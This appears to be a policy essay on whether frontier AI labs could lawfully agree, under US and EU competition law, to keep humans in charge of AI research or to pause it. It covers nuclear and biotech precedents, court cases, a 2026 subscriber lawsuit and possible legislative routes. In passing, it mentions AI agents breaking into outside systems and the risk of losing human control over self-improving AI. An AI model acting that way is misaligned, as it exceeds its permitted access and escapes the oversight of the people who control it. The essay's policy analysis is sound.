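American nuclear operators built a much stronger system. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident, and every operator of a US nuclear power plant joined. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies. INPO grades the plant from 1 to 5, keeps the report confidential and reveals the grades to all the companies' chief executives at a private meeting. By 2010 it had about 400 employees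 for 104 reactors, or almost four per reactor, while METR assessed all of Anthropic with two and a half employees.

INPO's chief executive, James Ellis, told a US government commission in 2010 that a typical plant had gone from about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s to none. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island.

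INPO relied heavily on the regulator and on an insurer. The operators' mutual insurance company requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. The regulator can close a plant, and in 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO had criticized the plant's management for years without much success. After the shutdown, it told the owner's directors that their executives had failed, and the company's chairman and president soon left.

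The operators also had less reason to cheat than AI labs do. Most of them sold electricity in separate regions, so they didn't compete for customers. They all expected to suffer if any of them had another serious accident. Some lab leaders also fear a shared disaster, but their companies compete directly for customers, staff and the lead in research.

Scientists showed in 1974 that a purely voluntary pause can hold for a short time. Eleven researchers, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, asked colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One could have made bacteria newly resistant to antibiotics or able to produce toxins, and the other would have inserted genes from animal viruses into bacteria. The pause lasted about seven months, with no known violations. In February 1975, around 140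 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments.

The researchers had asked for a narrow, temporary pause. A scientist who broke it would have gained little by keeping the work secret, because scientists earn credit by publishing, whereas an AI lab can profit from a discovery for months without telling anyone.

The rules that followed were also enforced through funding. From 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) required recipients of its research grants to follow its safety guidelines. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an experimental gene treatment on two patients abroad without his university's approval. He had to resign as head of his department and lost some of his federal funding.

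AI labs depend on insurers, lenders and cloud companies, though not on federal research grants. Any of these suppliers could make a clean report from the embedded evaluator a condition of its contract with a lab, much as the nuclear insurer requires INPO membership. It could do so without waiting for the others.

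## Whether competition law would forbid the agreement

The inspections and penalties that would hold the labs to their agreement would also make it look more like a cartel. US antitrust law is the main obstacle, because most of the leading labs are American. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court has long read this as banning only unreasonable restraints, since almost any contract restrains somebody's trade. A court would therefore ask whether the labs had agreed with one another, and then whether their agreement restrained competition unreasonably.

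### What counts as an agreement

Under Section 1, a shared commitment to a common plan counts as an agreement, even if it is unsigned and no court would enforce it. But similar behavior alone is not an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused the big regional phone companies of conspiring to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court threw out the complaint because each company might have stayed out for its own reasons, and the customers had alleged too little to suggest a conspiracy.

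A lab does not break Section 1 of the Sherman Act if it decides by itself to keep people in charge of its research, and neither does a rival that copies the policy a month later because customers like it.

A commitment that depends on rivals doing the same is legally riskier, because it invites them to respond. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of two Texas cinema chains wrote to eight film distributors, demanding that they make other cinemas charge higher minimum prices. The letter named all eight as recipients, so each distributor knew that the others had received the same demand. They largely complied. There was no direct evidence that the distributors had talked to one another, but the Court inferred an agreement because each had joined a plan that it knew depended on the others. If a lab offered to keep humans directing its AI research provided that four named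 rivals did the same, and all four announced the policy within a week, a court could infer an agreement in a similar way.

The FTC can challenge an invitation to collude under the FTC Act even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 it brought such a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had used an earnings call to explain how the company and its rival could end a price war.

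OpenAI's charter contains an older promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the other project would presumably have to consent to the assistance. The two companies might then have an agreement under which one of them stops competing.

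### Two ways of judging an agreement

Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, meaning that they refuse to hear any justification. Price fixing, dividing up a market and restricting output are the usual examples. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing harm to competition against benefits to competition. The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement substantially harmed competition in some market. The defendants can answer that it also helped competition, for instance by making possible a product that none of them could offer alone. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

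Suppose three labs agree that a person must approve every training run above $1 million. If a court applied the per se rule, a plaintiff would have to prove little more than that the agreement existed and caused damage. Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff would have to define a market, such as frontier models for business customers, and show that the three labs had power in it and that the approvals had made models worse, delayed their release or raised their price.

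Whether a court applies the per se rule or the rule of reason often decides the case. A brief that the Supreme Court cited in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021) counted 897 rule-of-reason decisions since 1977, and in 90% of them the plaintiff lost for failing to show a substantial harm to competition. Per se violations also carry a criminal risk. The Justice Department prosecutes secret price fixers and bid riggers, and executives can go to prison for up to ten years. The department would probably not prosecute executives over a safety agreement they had published, but a company's lawyers would still have to mention the possibility.

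### A limit on output or on method

A joint speed limit comes close to an output restriction, because the labs would be agreeing to hold back the quality of what they sell. A promise to pause research also comes close, since Felstead counts limits on development, as well as on production, as output restrictions.

A rule on human direction would limit how the labs work, but each lab could still decide how many models to build, how capable to make them, what to charge and when to release them. The labs would also still compete on how well their people direct research, so a lab with better tools for its reviewers could pull ahead. On this reading, the agreement resembles a shared safety procedure, such as requiring two pilots in a cockpit, and a court would probably judge it under the rule of reason.

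But an agreement about methods can still be illegal per se. In 1961, when a shortage threatened to raise the price of durum wheat, American macaroni makers agreed on a recipe of half durum and half other wheat. They could still sell as much macaroni as they wanted, but a federal appeals court held in *National Macaroni Manufacturers Association v. FTC* (1965) that the agreement was illegal per se because its purpose was to hold down the price of durum by stopping the companies from bidding against one another. A court would look for a similar purpose behind the labs' rule, and might find one if, say, an executive had written that human approval would let every lab spend less on computing.

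The rule's effect on research also matters, and it could grow. In the earlier example with very fast AI, the lab that kept people in charge was about 90% slower than a fully automated rival. A plaintiff's economist could present a gap like that as a cut in research output, whatever the labs called the rule. That argument would be much weaker while people slow research only slightly, as Google's findings suggest they do now. A lawful agreement might therefore become harder to defend as AI improves, even if its terms stay the same.

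The other clauses fall in between. A cap on computing used without human approval restricts an input, but a lab can use more by having a person approve more experiments. Disclosure restricts nothing, but it could cause a problem if the labs told one another when they expected to release models, because competitors can use such information to coordinate without a formal agreement.

### Three Supreme Court decisions

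*NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) is the leading case on output limits. The National Collegiate Athletic Association, which organizes American college sports, limited how many football games its members could show on television. No college could appear more than six times in two years. The universities of Oklahoma and Georgia sued, and the Supreme Court agreed that the rules limited output in a way that courts ordinarily condemn per se.

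The Court then declined to apply the per se rule, because college football can't exist without some restraints, such as an agreement among colleges on the number of players. It examined the television plan under the rule of reason and struck it down, because the plan raised prices and reduced output without making college football more competitive.

Labs could cite the case to show that even an open limit on output can get a full hearing. But the reason for that hearing doesn't apply easily to labs, because a lab can build and sell a model without its rivals' cooperation. Felstead thinks independent, objective tests might support an argument by analogy. The labs could also argue that courts have no experience with agreements about who directs AI research, since inexperience is sometimes a reason not to apply the per se rule. But in *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), doctors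 who had agreed on maximum fees made a similar argument about medicine, and the Court refused to justify the rule again for each new industry.

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is a bigger problem for the labs. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees until a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that competitive bidding would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. The Court called this defense "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, so the engineers could not ask a court to make an exception for their profession.

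Labs that blame competition for unsafe AI are making much the same argument. The strongest difference is that a client who wants a safe bridge can pay for a careful engineer, while most of the people whom an uncontrolled AI system might harm have no contract with any lab. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) gives this as a reason why a court might judge a monitored pause more charitably, though Felstead doesn't think the labs can count on it. The engineers also banned price competition on every project, safe or not, whereas a list of reserved decisions would apply only to steps that create a particular danger.

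Courts have sometimes upheld safety rules among competitors. In *Neeld v. National Hockey League* (1979), a player blind in one eye challenged a league rule that barred him. The federal appeals court for California and other western states applied the rule of reason and upheld the ban, because its main purpose was safety and any harm to competition was tiny. The decision binds trial courts in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based. But hockey teams, like college football teams, need common rules, and a rule that slowed the whole AI industry would harm competition more than the hockey rule did.

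The labs would do better to argue that human direction helps competition. Business customers can't easily tell whether a model's training was sound, and a common standard with an independent audit could let them compare suppliers. If that made more companies willing to buy AI, the labs could claim a benefit that the Sherman Act recognizes. They would need evidence, such as examples of customers who had refused to buy from unaudited labs.

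*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerns how competitors write such a standard. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many American states and cities adopt as law. When the association considered approving plastic tubing for electrical wires, makers of steel tubing recruited 230 people to join and vote against it. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. A plastics manufacturer won $3.8 million in damages, before tripling.

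The steel companies claimed the immunity that US law gives to people who lobby the government. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the association was a private body whose members had economic interests in the result. The Court recognized that a standard is implicitly an agreement not to make or buy certain products, but it didn't rule that standards are illegal. It said that private safety standards can help competition if they rest on objective expert opinion and a procedure that keeps interested companies from biasing them.

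This part of the reasoning applies well to an agreement among AI labs. A list of reserved decisions that independent specialists drafted after public comment would be much easier to defend than one that six labs' representatives negotiated in private. The case is less useful on enforcement, because the dispute was about how the association had adopted its code, and nobody had agreed to punish a company that ignored it.

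### Four designs, from least to most risky

The legal risk depends heavily on what the labs promise and to whom. Felstead graded versions of the coordinated pausing scheme, in which rivals stop work when one lab's model fails a test. The gradings also apply, with some adjustment, to an agreement on human direction. A joint boycott is an addition to his list:

| Design | Have the labs agreed with one another? | Likely legal test | Risk |
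|---|---|---|---|
| Independent announcements | No, if each lab really decides alone | None under Section 1 | Low |
| Separate contracts with a common auditor | Arguably, especially if one lab's duties depend on another's test results | Rule of reason, if the labs can persuade the court | Medium |
| Mutual pausing contract | Yes | Possibly the per se rule | High |
| Joint boycott of non-signatories | Yes | Probably the per se rule, if the boycotters control something that rivals need | Very high |

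Independent announcements carry little risk because Section 1 applies only to agreements. The risk rises if the announcements follow private meetings, or if each is conditional on the others.

Courts can find an agreement among the labs even if each lab signs a contract only with a common auditor. Toys "R" Us persuaded several toy makers, in separate deals, to withhold popular toys from discount warehouse clubs. Each maker agreed on condition that its competitors did too, and a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the makers had in effect agreed with one another. The same reasoning could apply if a lab must pause when the auditor reports that a rival's model has failed, because one company's result would then restrict another's output. Felstead still considers this arrangement more defensible than a direct contract among the labs. Courts would have even less reason to infer an agreement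 if each lab promised the auditor only that its own staff would make the reserved decisions, regardless of what other labs did.

A mutual pausing contract is clearly an agreement, and it covers research, development and supply. Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would condemn it per se. A mutual contract on human direction would be somewhat safer because the labs would keep working, but the risk would approach that of a pause if the approvals took months.

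The labs might organize a boycott of companies outside the agreement by persuading chipmakers and cloud companies to refuse service to any developer that rejects the rule. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that a gas industry association had denied its heater a safety seal after biased tests, and that gas companies had then refused to supply gas to anyone who used the heater. The Supreme Court held that the complaint described a per se violation, despite the association's stated interest in safety. Later decisions confine the per se rule mainly to boycotters with market power or control over something that competitors need. The makers of advanced AI chips would fit that description fairly well.

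Felstead's most important finding is that a pause needs commitments, notices, verification and consequences for cheating, and that these also prove the agreement's existence and terms. Prosecutors in a normal cartel case may spend years looking for proof that companies agreed, but here they could use the written contract. If the independent panel had fined a lab for letting an AI agent approve a training run, its ruling would prove that the labs regarded the rule as binding.

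Labs could try to avoid this by keeping the promise vague and the penalties informal, but rivals could not then rely on it. Writing everything down also has some legal value. Proof of an agreement harms the labs only if the agreement is unlawful, and under the rule of reason they can use a precise text to show that they restricted no more than safety required.

### What happened to carmakers that held back clean technology

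US and European authorities have accused carmakers of agreeing to hold back technology that would have protected the public. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over devices that reduce smog. It alleged that since 1953 the companies had agreed to share their patents on the devices, to publicize advances only together and to install devices only on dates they all accepted. According to the government, they could have fitted a device that captures crankcase gases on all 1962 models, but agreed to wait until 1963.

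The carmakers had also told California that exhaust controls could not be ready before the 1967 models. The state then approved devices from independent manufacturers, and the carmakers met the requirement for 1966. The case ended in October 1969 with a settlement in which the companies paid no fine and admitted nothing, but promised not to conspire to delay pollution controls and accepted limits on the technical information they could exchange.

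In the European Commission's case, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held regular technical meetings between 2009 and 2014 about a system for diesel cars that injects a fluid called AdBlue into exhaust gases to remove nitrogen oxides. They agreed on AdBlue tank sizes and how far a car could go between refills. Bigger tanks would have let the cars use more fluid and clean the exhaust better than the law required, and the agreement removed each company's uncertainty about whether the others would do this. In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel.

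In the AdBlue case, the Commission for the first time treated collusion over technical development alone, without price fixing or market sharing, as a cartel. It also told the companies that some of their cooperation was acceptable, including a standard filler neck for AdBlue and joint work on dosing software. Competitors may therefore develop a technology together as long as they don't agree to limit how much of it they use.

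The labs would be doing the opposite of what the carmakers did if they agreed to be more careful than competition allowed. This difference helps them less in US law than one might expect. The per se rule depends on the type of restraint, so a court that classified the agreement as an output restriction would not consider whether the output was dangerous. Under the rule of reason, the labs could distinguish their agreement from the carmakers' conduct, which reduced both competition and public safety. They would still have to overcome *Professional Engineers* before a court would count safety in their favor.

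It can also be unclear whether an agreement helps or harms safety. Automated research might produce better safety methods, so a plaintiff could say that the labs, like the carmakers, were holding back a protective technology. The comparison would be stronger if the labs treated the agreed minimum as a maximum. For example, if they all promised to wait 60 days before using a new model in research and agreed not to advertise a longer wait, they would have stopped competing on safety, much as the carmakers stopped competing to clean exhaust beyond the legal limit. An agreement that left every lab free to do more than the minimum would not resemble the carmakers' agreement in this way.

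A more recent case shows that companies may be investigated over a protective agreement even if they have a good defense and made the agreement with a state government. In 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen accepted stricter emissions targets in a deal with California. The Justice Department spent about five months investigating whether they had broken antitrust law, then dropped the matter in February 2020 without taking any action.

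### How Article 101 counts the benefits

EU competition law has a stricter ban than US law but accepts more justifications. Article 101(1) of the EU's governing treaty lists agreements that "limit or control" technical development among those it prohibits, so a joint limit on AI research would be an obvious target. Article 101(3) exempts an agreement if the companies can prove that it promotes technical or economic progress or improves production or distribution, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than is indispensable, and leaves substantial competition in the market.

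In a decision published in 2000, the Commission applied this exemption to an agreement among nearly all the washing-machine makers that sold in Europe. The companies had agreed to stop producing and importing their least energy-efficient machines. The agreement reduced choice and removed some cheap models, but the Commission estimated that its environmental benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of the machines. After *Professional Engineers*, a US court could not easily approve an agreement on that basis.

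The Commission's 2023 guidelines allow companies to count benefits to society if the customers harmed by an agreement are largely among those who benefit. The labs might meet this condition, since people who pay for AI would also benefit from keeping it under control. It would be harder to prove how large that benefit is. The Commission could calculate how much electricity an efficient washing machine saves, but nobody has a comparable figure for how much human approval of training runs reduces the chance of a disaster. The agreement must also leave substantial competition, which could be a problem if every leading lab joined, though less so if they could still compete on everything except who makes the reserved decisions.

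### The subscribers' suit

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay on pacing, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI arm, SpaceXAI, in federal court in northern California. They allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products and so restrained output and quality. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, has a single claim, under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The plaintiffs want triple damages for a nationwide class of paying subscribers and an order to end the alleged agreement.

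The complaint relies almost entirely on public evidence. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that it contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and posts by Musk, Altman and Hassabis the same day as acceptances. They also cite the employees' July petition, a working group of company representatives that has allegedly met since then, and a September 15 statement by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

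Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Two days later, Altman wrote that OpenAI did not believe it had to wait for an exemption. The plaintiffs present Amodei's remark as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's as proof that they went ahead deliberately.

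The posts are fairly weak evidence of an agreement because none of the executives accepted a particular limit. The petition asked the government to act, and US law generally protects joint lobbying. Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs because it concerns actual cooperation, but companies can work together on safety tests without agreeing to slow down. If a judge let the case proceed, the plaintiffs could demand internal messages, which might or might not reveal much more.

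The claim of harm is also unusual because subscription prices did not rise. The plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay partly for continuing improvements, so they are overcharged if the price stays the same while improvement slows. They concede that this effect has not yet appeared in products. Anthropic later delayed its next model, which gives them something more concrete to cite, although the company said the delay was its own decision.

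According to Huamani, the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. Stan adds that they don't accuse the labs of inventing their safety concerns. If the plaintiffs won, it would therefore be because the labs had acted jointly, which an agreement on human direction would also require.

According to Levine, the plaintiffs had served all four companies by October 3, but none had responded. Their responses were due on October 14 and 15, and the first case conference was set for December 23. No court had certified a class or ruled on whether the alleged agreement existed.

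### Is the risk overstated?

Several antitrust specialists think existing law can deal with safety cooperation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects experts' answers about rivals who agree to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities. Most opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One thought the rule of reason could handle "the current need for legitimate cooperation". Another expert, citing *Professional Engineers*, objected that courts and agencies should not weigh other benefits against harm to competition.

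Felstead shares some of the optimists' confidence. He thinks that companies are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns by testing one another's models, sharing incident reports or even developing models jointly, and that courts would probably uphold most such work. Antitrust investigations are also expensive, so agencies choose their targets carefully.

Some critics suspect that the labs exaggerate the danger because they want an antitrust exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for one a ruse. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a coordinated slowdown, and that the Trump administration described the request as "moat-digging". The suspicion is reasonable, and Altman's remark that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption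 lends it some support. But an administration that distrusts the labs' motives might also sue them, so its hostility makes the legal risk more credible.

On the opposing view, the threat of litigation deters labs even if they would eventually win. A company that loses an antitrust case pays three times the damage, and other customers can then sue too. State attorneys general can sue regardless of what the federal agencies decide. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their shareholdings to press coal companies to cut production for the sake of the climate. A federal judge let most of the case proceed in August 2025. State officials who object to a slowdown in AI could bring a similar case.

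The possible damages are large but would not ruin a leading lab. Suppose a court found that a slowdown had made a $20 monthly subscription worth $18, and that 10 million people had paid for a year. The overcharge would be $240 million, or $720 million after trebling. With 100 million subscribers over three years, the trebled amount would be $21.6 billion. Any one defendant could have to pay the whole amount, because federal law gives it no right to make the others contribute. Even $21.6 billion is only about 2% of the value of a $1 trillion company. A court order to abandon the agreement might matter more, since labs that had given up some of their lead to keep people in charge would have done so for nothing.

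The legal risk depends on what the labs promise. It is probably overstated for disclosure, shared tests and a published list of decisions reserved for humans that slows research only a little, but it is real for a joint speed limit or a pause with penalties. A binding contract to keep humans directing research falls in between, and there is no decided case on anything quite like it. The Justice Department could decide not to challenge such a contract, but that choice would not bind the states or the subscribers in California.

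## Legal routes by which competitors could agree

US competition law has no general permit that rivals can get before they cooperate. It offers several partial substitutes, and Congress could create better ones. To compare them, suppose that five labs sign a contract requiring a person to authorize every AI-designed training run that costs more than $1 million. An independent panel checks the records and can fine a lab that lets an AI system authorize a run.

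The routes below run roughly from those that need least from the government to those that need most:

| Route | Who must act | Likely time | What it offers | Can customers and states still sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent policies | Each lab | Days or weeks | No agreement, so no violation | Yes, but they must prove an agreement |
| Open standards body | The body and its members | One to three years | A full hearing for the body | Yes |
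| Registered joint venture | The labs | Up to 90 days after signing | A full hearing and no triple damages | Yes, for their actual losses |
| Review letter or advisory opinion | Justice Department or FTC | Often months | A statement of whether the agency would object | Yes |
| New guidelines | Both agencies | Months or longer | A general account of what the agencies would challenge | Yes |
| Defense Production Act agreement | The president and the attorney general | Several months | A defense to federal and similar state claims | Yes, but the defense should defeat most suits |
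| Law imposing the duty | Congress and the president | Probably over a year | No agreement, so no violation | Hardly, if the labs only obey the law |
| Statutory exemption | Congress and the president | Probably over a year | A defense to federal and similar state claims | Yes, but the labs win if they prove the defense |

### Acting without permission

Each lab could adopt the authorization rule by itself. This carries little legal risk as long as no lab makes its policy conditional on what the others do.

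No lab could then enforce the rule against another. But if the labs wrote the rule into their safety frameworks, California could enforce it under SB 53, at least until the labs changed those frameworks.

The labs could also ask an open standards body to write the rule. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey thought such a body might deal with safety concerns under existing law. Customers, academics and smaller developers would take part, and anyone who objected could appeal. The International Organization for Standardization usually takes about three years to produce a standard. A body three times as fast would still take a year, which is a long time when lab leaders expect AI to fully automate their research by 2028.

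Since 2004, federal law has required courts to judge qualifying standards bodies under the rule of reason. A body that notifies the antitrust agencies also avoids triple damages. But these protections don't cover the companies that take part in the body, so a plaintiff could still seek triple damages from the five labs.

In the example, the body could publish the $1 million rule and certify labs that follow it. Each lab would decide for itself whether to seek a certificate. The labs would probably have to give up the fines, because a contract to punish anyone who ignores the standard would be a separate agreement among competitors.

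### Registering a joint venture

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA), first passed in 1984, encourages competitors to do research together. Courts must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing and later lose an antitrust suit under federal or similar state law, they owe only actual damages rather than triple. In the earlier example of 100 million subscribers who each overpaid by $2 a month for three years, the labs would owe $7.2 billion instead of $21.6 billion.

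Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that registration probably wouldn't help AI labs much, because researchers who discover an urgent danger rarely have a formal contract to register. The five labs in the example do have a contract, but it doesn't qualify. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that the Act excludes agreements that restrict output. It also excludes most restrictions on research that the partners do outside the venture, and the authorization rule would restrict each lab's own training runs.

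The labs could register a joint project to build better tools for human reviewers, or to test whether reviewers reject flawed proposals, but they would need another legal route for the promise itself. Felstead suggests that Congress amend the Act to allow limits on output that demonstrably reduce a risk, through a transparent process with a time limit and a review. Such an amendment could also cover the authorization rule.

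### Asking an agency first

Before signing, the labs could send their contract to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. The department answers in a business review letter, which states only its current enforcement intentions. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. Neither document binds a court, a state or a private plaintiff, and either agency can later change its position. A favorable letter would still make a federal case unlikely, and a judge in a private suit might find its reasoning persuasive.

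Just Security notes that both procedures often take months. They can be much faster in an emergency. In March 2020 the agencies promised to answer urgent requests about the pandemic within seven days of receiving the information they needed. Less than two weeks later, the Justice Department cleared a plan by rival medical suppliers to cooperate on getting protective equipment to hospitals.

The five labs would have a reasonable argument for a favorable letter. If a large training run takes eight weeks and authorization adds one day, the rule makes the run less than 2% longer. The labs could also point out that each still controlled its own output. They might find the fines harder to explain, since a penalty that one competitor can trigger against another looks more like cartel discipline.

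Labs would gain little by choosing the friendlier agency. Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* reports that a Supreme Court decision has left the FTC as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is. A lab seeking a letter from either agency therefore has to consider what the president's advisers think of the agreement.

### Replacing the guidelines

In 2000 the two agencies issued general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They withdrew these in December 2024, saying the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect later developments in the law. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, voted against the withdrawal.

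In the first half of 2026 the agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines. RAND, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and several others asked them to cover AI security. The inquiry had produced no guidance on AI when Just Security examined the subject in the second half of the year, and the Chamber's experts were still asking for it in November.

The labs would get little help from the old guidelines even if the agencies brought them back. Those guidelines offered a "safety zone" to collaborators whose combined market share was no more than 20%, and five leading labs would have far more. A separate zone for research required at least three other independent research efforts with comparable resources and incentives. Chinese developers might count, but the labs would have to prove it. Neither zone covered agreements that are illegal per se.

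New guidelines would have to address the labs' problem directly, for example by stating that the agencies would apply the rule of reason to an agreement on who authorizes AI research, as long as each lab kept control of its own prices, output and release dates. Felstead wants the guidelines to explain when even a joint pause would qualify. The five labs could then sign with much less fear of the federal agencies. Even with such guidelines, the subscribers who sued in September could have brought the same case, and so could a state attorney general.

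### A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor an agreement among competitors and protect them when they carry it out. Congress has to renew most of the Act's powers periodically, but section 708 does not expire.

The president or a delegate must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense or to preparations for it. Companies then draft an agreement at meetings that a federal official chairs. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chairman, must find that no agreement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. An approved agreement lasts up to five years. Participants can use it as a defense against antitrust claims under federal law and similar state laws, unless their purpose was to violate those laws.

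Setting up a voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act can take a few months. The Federal Emergency Management Agency held a public meeting on a pandemic supply agreement in May 2020, and the agreement took effect in August. The Trump administration began using section 708 for a consortium of nuclear fuel companies in 2025, so it is familiar with the procedure.

The five labs could present uncontrolled AI research as a threat to national defense, particularly after AI agents broke into outside systems. But governments have mostly used section 708 to increase supplies of goods such as masks, tanker ships or nuclear fuel, and a plaintiff could argue that a limit on research does the opposite. The labs would reply that a model nobody can control is of little use to the military. They might well win if they had a formal finding from the attorney general.

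The labs could not rely on the White House's informal support. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had bought up gasoline to support its price argued that federal officials had known about and approved of the program. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no antitrust immunity, because Congress had set out a specific procedure for obtaining immunity and the companies had not followed it. For the same reason, President Trump's signature on the White House Accord would not protect a separate contract among the labs.

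### A law that imposes the duty

If a statute required human authorization, the labs would not need to agree with one another. Felstead argues that companies complying with a legal duty are plainly not conspiring, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear.

The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to rent control in *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986). Landlords argued that a Berkeley, California, ordinance amounted to price fixing because it stopped all of them from charging more than the permitted rent. The Court rejected the claim because the city had imposed the limits and the landlords had merely obeyed.

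The labs could draft the duty together and ask Congress to pass it, because US law generally protects joint lobbying. The law could require a named employee to authorize any AI-designed training run costing more than $1 million and allow government inspectors to check the records. It would bind the five labs and any American rival that refused to sign. The labs would face antitrust risk again only if they made a further agreement, for example to raise the standard together or to punish a company themselves.

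Congress has not come close to passing such a law. On September 29, the day the companies signed the Accord, opponents blocked Senator Mark Warner's bill to create an AI Safety Board. Six days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed a ban on superintelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Progressives also envisioned a new Department of Artificial Intelligence.

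By December 4, Congress had three more detailed proposals to consider, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe:

- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act** is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy.
- **The FRONTIER Act**, which Representative Lori Trahan has revised, is the least prescriptive of the three.

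Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could test advanced models and block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so a state could still impose its own duty.

These bills focus on whether a model is dangerous. A developer could let AI agents design and authorize a training run and still receive approval after submitting the finished model for testing. Congress would have to amend one of the bills to require that people stay in charge of the research.

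The current Congress also has very little time left, because it ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, which Democrats will control, but the president could veto them. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* recommends that the House and Senate form a joint committee to deal with automated AI research. A joint committee might stop several committees from competing over the subject, but it would not itself produce a law.

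### The exemption that Schiff and Banks proposed

An exemption would allow labs to make an agreement but not require them to. Schiff, a Democrat, and Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, tried to add one to the annual defense bill in July. The text of their amendment is in the Congressional Record (2026). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in that legislation earlier in the year. On July 23, Schiff and Banks introduced their proposal as a separate bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. Stan notes that Congress had still not enacted an exemption when the subscribers sued in September.

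The amendment covers six kinds of risk. One is AI that improves itself, or substantially helps AI improve itself, in a way that creates a reasonable risk of weapons development, damage to critical infrastructure or loss of human control. Companies could share information about such risks. They could also coordinate on "delaying or otherwise limiting" the training and development of AI if they first gave the attorney general written notice of the risk and the proposed restriction.

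The authorization rule would fit this description fairly well. The five labs could begin once they had sent their notice, since the amendment doesn't require approval. If a customer sued, the labs would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of reducing a covered risk, so an executive's email about saving money on computing could put the whole defense in doubt.

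The exemption also applies to state antitrust laws that are consistent with federal ones, because it uses the definition of antitrust law in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. A state attorney general who sued under such a law would therefore face the same defense. Just Security adds that the Justice Department could ask a court to stop an arrangement that was reasonably likely to increase the danger, even if the labs had acted in good faith.

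Two parts of the drafting are weaker. The exemption protects exchanges of "information or assistance" for the purpose of coordinating limits, and a court might not read that as covering fines. The amendment also explicitly rules out boycotts and price fixing for information sharing, but not for coordinated limits. Congress could easily close that gap, and even without a fix, a lab that organized a boycott of chip supplies to a rival would have to prove that its only purpose was safety.

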